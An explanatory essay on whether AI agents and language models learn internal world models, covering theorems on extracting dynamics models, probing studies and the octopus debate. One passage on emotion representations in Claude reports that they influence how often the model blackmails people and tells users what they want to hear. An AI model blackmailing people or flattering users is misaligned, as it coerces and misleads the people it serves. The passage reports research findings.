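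The chance of at most $k$ successes in $m$ attempts is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{m}{r}P^r(1-P)^{m-r}$$

If $P$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An ideal robot therefore turns right for every $k$ up to six and left from seven onwards. The researchers see it switch at seven, divide seven by the ten attempts, and get 0.7.

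An imperfect robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose an option half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers can reconstruct a complete dynamics model by repeating these questions for every state, action and next state. The method uses only the agent's choices and, unlike a probe, is not trained on correct answers, so the information must have come from the agent.

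### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt has two sub-goals, getting to the sill and trying to cross it, and the first turn adds one more, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. For an agent with no failures ($\delta = 0$) and an event with a probability of 0.5, the limit on the error is $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.1. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so for all goals up to a depth of 501, the limit is again 0.1. Even a poor agent must therefore have learned an accurate model if its failure rate is no higher for very long goals.

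For rare events, the limit on the error can exceed the probability itself. If $P$ is 0.01 and the depth is 51, the limit is about 0.02. An ideal agent would always bet that the event would not happen in 25 attempts, and it would make the same choices for any probability up to about 0.027. An agent that treated the event as impossible would do equally well on these questions. The depth would have to be about 20,000 to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of $P$. An agent can therefore be very capable by this standard without having learned about rare events, including very damaging ones.

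Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals up to a depth of 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Using deeper goals hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents, presumably because their knowledge was inaccurate. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked because their average failure rate was low.

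These agents planned with an explicit dynamics model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, using only the agent's choices, but not that a model-free agent would learn one.

### Accurate in places

The theorem requires the same failure rate for every goal up to a given depth, which becomes unrealistic as the depth grows. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered agents that choose without randomness, based only on the current state and the goal. They proved that any suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 at some depth. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best possible one to succeed at a step it has to repeat 100 times will complete the whole task only 37 per cent as often.

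Lu and colleagues therefore tested agents on goals that depend on a single transition, such as crossing the sill. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, its choices determine an estimate with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

In their experiments, this limit was 0.67 percentage points at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. However, their method certifies a transition only by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability, which researchers must already know. Researchers can therefore use the method to confirm that an agent knows part of its environment, but not to learn anything new about the environment.

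They also put an agent in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper where certification had failed. This agent also planned with an explicit learned model. Jinke He and colleagues found something similar for MuZero, whose model was accurate mainly for the moves it usually made.

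### Agents that only react

The theorem depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals, which it must achieve with its next action, without having learned a dynamics model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. If turning left gets the robot into the bedroom with a probability of 0.9 and turning right with 0.2, it should turn left. It should also turn left if the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.02, so its choice does not show which pair is correct. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, and the agent's choices contain no information about the probabilities.

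This gives some support to Rodney Brooks. His robot Herbert pursued a longer goal when it fetched soda cans, but that was only one goal, and the theorem applies to agents that are good at many.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot see the whole state.

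For random choices, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two alternatives at the sill would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. With a lower failure rate, it has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap between the two is large enough. After $m$ attempts, the error is at most

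$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For 25 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, this is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent makes an informed choice only at the first step and then moves at random. It has unlimited time, so it eventually makes all its attempts at the sill without knowing it has. It still needs to know how likely each attempt is to succeed in order to choose the better alternative at the start.

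This result depends on goals that refer to the actual state. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Real agents have limited time, so the result is weak evidence about what they must learn about things they cannot observe.

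Cifuentes also proved that goals with only two simple alternatives are enough. Researchers could ask the robot to choose between getting over the sill once and failing several times in a row. If $P$ is 0.2, seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) are slightly more likely than one success, but eight (probability 0.17) are less likely. An ideal robot's choices in these two cases would show that $P$ is between 0.188 and 0.203.

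### Changed environments

Because the agent sees the whole state, a dynamics model extracted this way correctly predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. It may still fail when something other than the agent changes the environment. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model.

Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals, as with the lamp and the fan that always came on together. Richens and colleagues explain this with a state that has two parts, $X$ and $Y$, where $X$ affects $Y$ within a single time step. To plan for any goal, the agent needs only

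$$P(X_{t+1}, Y_{t+1} \mid a_t, X_t, Y_t)$$

which is the probability of each combination of next values. Almost any set of such probabilities is compatible with $X$ causing $Y$ and also with $Y$ causing $X$. The agent can therefore be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true.

Different abilities therefore require different kinds of model. An agent with immediate goals needs only to rank its actions, one with many long-term goals needs a dynamics model, and one that must cope with many changes to its environment needs a causal model.

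### When training recovers hidden variables

Many networks do not pursue goals. Zhang and colleagues asked when these networks recover the hidden variables behind their data, which would give them a state representation. Their proof relies on an inductive bias towards simple functions.

They treat every variable as either 1 or −1, so that any function becomes a sum of products of variables. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number of variables in its largest product. For example, suppose an Othello network receives a disc's colour, $c$, and whose turn it is, $b$. The hidden variables are $b$ and $m = c \times b$, which shows whether the disc belongs to the player to move. If the network has a single task that depends on $m$, calculating the answer directly has a complexity of 2. Calculating the hidden variables first has a complexity of 4, made up of 2 for $m$,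 1 for $b$ and 1 for getting the answer from $m$. A network that prefers simple solutions would therefore not represent the hidden variables.

With $k$ such tasks, the direct solutions have a total complexity of $2k$, while using a shared representation has a total of $3 + k$, which is simpler when there are more than three tasks. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which suggests why training on varied tasks might lead a network to form a state representation when training on one task does not.

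Training a network on many tasks does not guarantee that it finds the true hidden variables. If the tasks are a random sample of all possible functions, every representation that contains enough information is equally complex on average. But if the sample even slightly favours tasks that are simple functions of the hidden variables, the simplest solution recovers those variables exactly, apart from their order and sign. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the limit of infinitely many tasks.

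The proof depends heavily on its assumption about the tasks, which comes close to defining the true variables as those that make most tasks simple. That is reasonable for Othello, where the legal moves depend on who owns each disc, but less so for the skin-lesion network, because a ruler in the photograph was also a simple guide to the right answer. The proof also assumes that training finds the simplest solution, which real training may not do.

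The network's design matters too, because it affects which functions are simple for the network. In a transformer that predicted the motion of thrown and colliding balls, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the ReLU functions with squaring and linear functions. This roughly halved the transformer's error on speeds and sizes outside the training data, although both versions had almost no error on the training data. Squaring suits this task because the distance a ball falls grows with the square of the time.

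### Information and use

A critic can accept Richens and colleagues' proof and still deny that the agent has a dynamics model, because the agent's choices may contain enough information to calculate the transition probabilities even if the agent never represents them. Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan.

An agent could pass the test by using a table. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 questions about each, the agent could store its 50,000 first moves in the table. It would need another 400 entries for the best action from each state towards each target state. This agent would make the right choices for all the goals used in the proof, and researchers could extract an accurate dynamics model from those choices. But the table would contain no probabilities,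 so the agent would resemble the tic-tac-toe program that stored every game.

A table is no longer possible if the agent has to be good at every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows as

$$2^{2^{\,n|S||A|}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Their product is 100 in the small environment, so no table could cover even the goals of depth two. An agent that does well at nearly all of them has to calculate its choices from something more compact. A dynamics model is the obvious candidate, because the agent could use it to plan for any goal. But this argument is not part of the proof, and it does not rule out other compact methods, such as a large collection of overlapping rules like those in the Othello network.

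Behaviour can also suggest a model that the agent does not have. Virgo and colleagues proved their own version of the good regulator theorem. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about the environment that it updates with each sensor reading. They stress that these beliefs are partly the observer's choice and may be trivial, which is how they explain robots that seem to work without a model.

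Lu and colleagues proved that an agent that performs poorly in its real environment can look competent in an imaginary one. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner always turns left to find a bedroom that is on the right, an observer who assumes it is competent would infer that the bedroom is on the left. Richens and colleagues avoid this mistake because they measure success in the real environment.

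The theorem therefore does not prove that an agent plans, or that a simple probe could read the probabilities from its activations. But the objection does not affect the claim that the agent must have learned the information. If a robot has no way to find out how often it gets over the sill, it cannot reliably choose the better alternative, whatever its design. To show that an agent also stores this information as a model and uses it, researchers have to examine its internals, as they did with the Sokoban agents.

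The method can also miss a model that an agent has learned. An agent might know its environment well but plan badly, and its choices would then be a poor guide to what it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find the model in such a case.

### Which systems meet the assumptions

Few of the systems described so far meet the assumptions of the theorem on long goals. AlphaZero, MuZero, the Sokoban agents and the Breakout agent each learned to pursue one goal per game. The theorem doesn't imply that such agents have a dynamics model, so any model they have needs another explanation, such as the benefit of looking ahead in Sokoban. The blind navigation agents had many goals, but each was to reach a single place. Such goals have a depth of one, and the theorem gives no useful limit on the error at that depth. The theorem doesn't apply to weather networks and video generators,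 because they don't choose actions to achieve goals.

The closest match is agents trained to follow instructions in temporal logic, the formal language that Richens and colleagues use to define goals. Several of these agents can follow new instructions without further training, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from them. If the agents had no explicit dynamics model, extracting models from them would be a much better test than the experiment with 20 states. Researchers would also have to measure how often the agents failed at long goals, since success on a new instruction with three steps is weak evidence of success on one with 50.

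Several of the assumptions don't hold for a robot vacuum cleaner in a real home. It can't see the whole state, and its chance of getting over the sill changes as its wheels wear down. It also can't return to every earlier state, because if it falls down the stairs, it can't climb back up. Richens and colleagues expect general competence to be even harder to achieve in such environments, but they say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't observe.

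## Why is the claim more disputed for language models?

The claim is harder to test for language models than for other networks, and people often tie it to the larger question of whether these systems understand what they write. Two common objections justify extra caution. The facts researchers read from a language model's activations may reflect only which words occur together, and nobody can write down the complete state of the world that text describes. Two other objections, that text is not contact with the world and that language models don't understand text, are mostly not about internal models.

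### Believers and sceptics

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on the sentiment neuron, states one of the strongest versions of the claim. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he says, as quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, and he thinks a network that learns to predict the text also learns a compressed, usable representation of people and their motives. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also found it obvious that a language model must contain a small-scale model of reality like the one Craik described. *From Tokens to States* (2026) claims just as confidently that language models develop world models in their activations.

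On the other side, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the success of language models to approximate retrieval from an enormous memory. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability without reference to meaning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the debate over whether these models are parrots or have world models as still central to research on language.

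Others hold intermediate views. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell accepts that there is some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, but finds no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in language models. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner treat the question as empirical. In 2024 they warned against concluding that a system lacks an ability just because one can also describe its workings in simpler terms, such as predicting the next word.

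These positions conflict less than they seem to. LeCun is discussing human-level intelligence and, by his own definition, a causal model, while much of the opposing evidence concerns state representations. A language model could have many state representations without having a causal model.

In the best-known poll, a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey was done before ChatGPT and was about understanding, so it is weak evidence of what researchers now think about internal models. No later poll seems to have repeated the question.

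### An octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one islander.

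The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that answer. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use $e$ to communicate. They define understanding as working out $i$ from $e$. Because $i$ concerns things outside language and the octopus receives only $e$, they conclude that no amount of additional text would help it.

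*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) replies that meaning depends less on reference, the link between a word and a thing, than this argument assumes. People can imagine a postage stamp made of glass, or one too small to see, because they know that a stamp is something people buy and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and a network can learn those from text. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models needed only a few examples to match their colour words to real colours, which suggests that the relations between the words were already right.

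Another reply is that a language model's words may refer to things. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but people can still refer to him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes a standard view that they can do so because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to the poet. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that training text has the same kind of history, which may be enough for a model's words to refer. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on whether meaning is only reference or also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it stands for.

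A network can contain a model of the world whichever of these theories is right. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) illustrates this with a translation program that consults a rich internal model of the world for every sentence. Under Bender and Koller's definition, the program would still have no access to meaning if it had learned that model from language alone. Like the octopus, the Othello network has only received symbols, in its case for moves, and couldn't pick out a real disc. Researchers could still read the state of the board from its activations and change its moves by editing that state. Craik required a model to work in the same way as the thing it imitates, and a system can meet that requirement without direct contact with the thing.

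The octopus argument does raise the question of whether text contains enough information to build internal models. Bender and Koller note that words may not be distributed in the same way as the things they describe. For example, people have little reason to write that a dog has four legs, and more reason to mention one that has three. People also make mistakes, tell lies and write fiction.

Piantadosi and Hill are more hopeful because people's concepts produced the text, so a network might be able to infer the concepts from the text, much as a physicist can work out gravity from the Moon's movements. They also compare text to readings taken over time from a single sensor, which can reveal the full state of a system under Takens's theorem. These are only analogies, and no theorem guarantees anything similar for text. The network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without acquiring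 a usable law of gravity also shows that a network may not learn everything it could from its data. But cameras and weather stations also leave things out, and text can supply what they lack, such as the results of experiments and explanations of what caused what.

The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data. One of their examples is a language model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and then asked to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which list inputs and their correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner that could interpret these tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java. The leading language models of 2026 have been trained on pictures as well as text, and on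 programming tasks in which a computer ran their code and scored the result. The argument still applies to many of the older, text-only models whose activations researchers have studied.

### Maps and dates in Llama-2

The best-known evidence from inside a language model consists of maps and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of places, people, artworks and news stories and ran them through the Llama-2 models. They then trained linear probes to predict where each place was or when each event had happened. They obtained these values of $R^2$ for the smallest and largest models:

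| Predicted from the name | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date, newspaper headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

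More complex probes did little better, so the information was already in a simple form. The larger model was more accurate on every set, and its relative advantage was greatest for New York, where most of the places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from their probes rather than the network. If the network represented only which country each place was in, a probe could learn to put every French town in the middle of France, and the result would still look like a map. They therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from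 the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the network itself represents location.

Barenholtz, who found that static word vectors reproduce much of the map, also tested the country explanation. He removed from the activations of the smallest Llama-2 model everything that a linear calculation could predict from a place's country. The probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less, so almost all its accuracy had depended on information about the country. But a new probe trained on what remained could still partly predict which places in a country lay further north or east, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could explain, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The model therefore had some information that these word vectors lack about where places lie within a country.

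The results for dates are less impressive. Because the data cover nearly 3,000 years, guessing the average year of death for a person's century gives an $R^2$ of almost exactly 1. The probes could hardly put people from the same century in order by year of death. Static vectors that Barenholtz matched to the right person scored 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same people, a difference too small to be reliable. But when he left out whole periods, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and the static vectors did worse than guessing the average, so the model may represent a little more about time than the static vectors do.

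Gurnee and Tegmark also found a neuron in the smallest model that tended to vary with a work's release date. They gave the model sentences to continue, such as "[title] by [artist] was written in 19". When they fixed the neuron at different values, the decade that the model predicted changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. Word vectors can't explain this result, because it concerns what the network does with the information. But the test was small, and the neuron may respond to associations with an era rather than to a position on a timeline.

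These maps are state representations at most, and Gurnee and Tegmark state that they are not a dynamic causal model. They also differ from the Othello network's board, which changes with every move and which the network has to work out. Paris stays in one place, and its location appears on thousands of web pages. Li and colleagues therefore want more work before they call the maps "learned" in their sense of the word.

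### No complete state to check

Researchers who study an Othello network can calculate the true contents of every square and compare them with the probe's predictions. For a language model, the environment is everything people write about, including imaginary places and other people's beliefs. Nobody has a list of all its possible states or an agreed way to describe them. Researchers can only test fragments they choose in advance, and the result for one fragment doesn't reveal much about the rest.

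Such fragments correspond to what Li and colleagues call local models, which work only in some situations. Their example comes from Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who in 2021 gave a language model descriptions of a series of actions in a restricted setting. They could read the resulting state from the model's activations with accuracy that was far from perfect but much better than chance. The experiment did not show that the model used the same representation when it read about other subjects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports a set of directions in the activations that corresponds to the positions of objects.

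In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported that they could decode which emotion a character in a story was feeling from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the writer had been instructed never to name it. Barenholtz repeated the decoding on similar stories with averaged word vectors, which ignore word order. This method identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for guessing, so a story evidently still contains vocabulary associated with the emotion when the emotion itself isn't named.

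However, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these representations affect Claude's behaviour, including how often it blackmails people and tells users what they want to hear. Barenholtz acknowledges that word vectors can't account for such effects. He suggests testing models on texts in which one fact changes while the wording stays nearly the same.

Mitchell places this kind of evidence on Andreas's spectrum. She compares the geography in Llama-2 to a map, and a model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knows of little evidence that language models contain anything like a simulator that captures causes, which is the most powerful type on the spectrum.

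### Grids made of words

Researchers can get round the lack of a complete state by inventing a small world inside the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave language models a long random walk across it, written as a list of words. The models received no picture of the grid. Earlier work had shown that activations come to reflect such a grid as the list gets longer, and Lepori and colleagues confirmed this. One of their measures was

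$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The value falls as neighbouring words become more similar inside the network.

The models did not always use what they represented. When they continued the list, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the list was in a user's message, so that a few formatting markers separated it from the answer, they often failed to do so, although their activations reflected the grid at least as well.

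Lepori and colleagues then showed the models several pairs of words in which the second word was two squares below the first, and asked them to complete a new pair. Models with downloadable weights answered about 40 per cent correctly on the small grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some exceeded 75 per cent, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty.

The tests also included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason in writing before they answer. These models did much better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini solved the task almost perfectly when it received the coordinates.

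In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt was part of the problem. Before the real task, they showed the models up to 32 worked examples from other grids, each with its words in different places, so the models couldn't copy an answer. The examples improved performance in nine models from seven families, and they helped even when the other grids had a different shape.

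Probes could read the grid from the models' activations equally well with or without examples in the prompt. But the examples changed where in the activations the grid was represented, so a probe trained on prompts with examples couldn't read it from prompts without them. When Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded the grid, the models' answers suffered more than when they erased random directions, and the difference was larger when the prompt included examples. They therefore think the examples move the representation to a place where later calculations can use it. Their comparison with random directions doesn't rule out that erasing other relevant information would do as much harm.

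Word statistics from training can't explain these grids, because the researchers assigned the words at random. The statistics of the prompt might explain some of them, since neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the list. A network could bring neighbouring words closer together just by mixing each word with those around it. The erasure experiment is therefore more informative than the probes. It supports a state representation that is strongly local, in that a network may contain it but not use it until the prompt triggers its use. The detailed results come from models with 4 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

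### Understanding

Researchers could answer whether the Sokoban agent represents the route of a box and whether changing that representation changes its moves. Nobody asks whether the agent understands what a box is. With language models, people often go from discussing an internal model to discussing understanding, and then meaning or even feelings. Barenholtz notes that researchers discuss findings about pain and emotion in connection with whether language models are sentient. Each of these claims is more consequential than the one before, and a person who rejects the last may also reject the evidence for the first. Li and colleagues think that asking whether a network "understands" its input invites misunderstandings, whereas their own definition leads to questions that experiments can settle.

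Language models' behaviour deserves more suspicion, though, because people readily attribute intentions to whoever seems to be writing to them. In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus's answer about the catapult passes because the islander makes sense of it. Some people became attached to ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. Brooks had given a similar warning about observers of his can-collecting robot, and fluent conversation is even more persuasive. This is a reason to discount impressions from talking to a model, but not results from probes and interventions.

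### What success shows

Bender and Koller tried the message about the bear on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in response to the same message. By 2026 language models have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades and work for hours as software agents.

Language models have written proofs that nobody had written before, which counts heavily against the idea that they only retrieve what people have already written. It also counts against Bender and Koller's expectation that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up its deception. Their claim about meaning is harder to refute this way, partly because it rests on a definition and partly because current models have learned from more than text.

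As with smaller networks, a language model's success on new problems shows that it isn't just looking up stored answers, but it could still be using a very large collection of local rules. Mitchell thinks language models may work this way, and that people use a mixture of such rules and more abstract models. She adds that people may need abstract models because their memory is so limited, a constraint that applies much less to a network with billions of weights.

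The strength of the evidence also depends on the subject. A mathematical proof consists of symbols, so a language model working on one processes the proof itself rather than a description of it, and the same is largely true of a computer program. Success in these fields is good evidence that a model can represent mathematical structures or the state of a program, but weaker evidence that it represents physical events, such as what happens to a glass when someone bumps the table.

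A language model that reasons in writing may also need to represent less of the world internally. It can write down the position of every piece in a game and reread its notes, much as Brooks's robots kept checking the world itself. Lepori and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives models another way to encode a new environment. When they removed the written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on their tasks, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better.

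The theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues may not apply to language models. Those that act as agents pursue a huge variety of goals, but nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's assumptions. Language models' abilities can also be very uneven. In 2025 a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested failed to find a word two squares down on a grid. Newer models may well do better, but success in one field is little guarantee of a usable world model in another.

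### Is there a double standard?

People on both sides cite small networks as evidence about language models. *From Tokens to States* calls the Othello network the cleanest demonstration that language models contain models of the world. Quanta Magazine calls the network trained on Manhattan routes a language model, and uses its trouble with detours as evidence against the claim. Neither network had processed an English sentence, so while they show what transformers can learn from sequences and how they can fail, each language model has to be tested separately.

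Critics sometimes hold language models to a stricter standard. The networks trained on routes, orbits and proteins all failed when researchers changed the conditions or the task, and the debate that followed was usually about what partial model or rule of thumb each had learned. When a language model fails, critics more often conclude that it has no model and only imitates. Quanta Magazine, for example, treats "bags of heuristics" as an alternative to a model of the world, although many local rules can together form a coherent model, as they apparently do in the Othello network trained on random games.

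Some critics hold other systems to the same standard as language models. Mitchell does this with the Breakout agent and the Othello network, and LeCun doesn't accept video generators as models of the world either. Bender and Koller's requirement of a link to things outside language would count equally against the Othello network, but hardly anyone raises it in that case.

The standard of evidence can also be too low for language models. Researchers followed up their probes of the Othello network with interventions. But the maps in Llama-2 became famous mainly because of probes, and Barenholtz didn't compare them with static word vectors on the same data until 2026.

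A higher standard is reasonable for two reasons. Training text often states the facts that a probe later finds, so to show that a model has done more than memorize, researchers have to test it on facts that no text states, such as the layout of an invented grid. The claims about language models are also often much broader. Sutskever's version includes people's hopes and motivations, while the claim about Othello covers 64 squares, and a handful of local state representations isn't enough to support a claim that broad. But for the narrower claim that a language model represents where the objects are in the story it is reading, a probe that beats the right baselines and an intervention that works should count as much as they do for a network that plays a board game.
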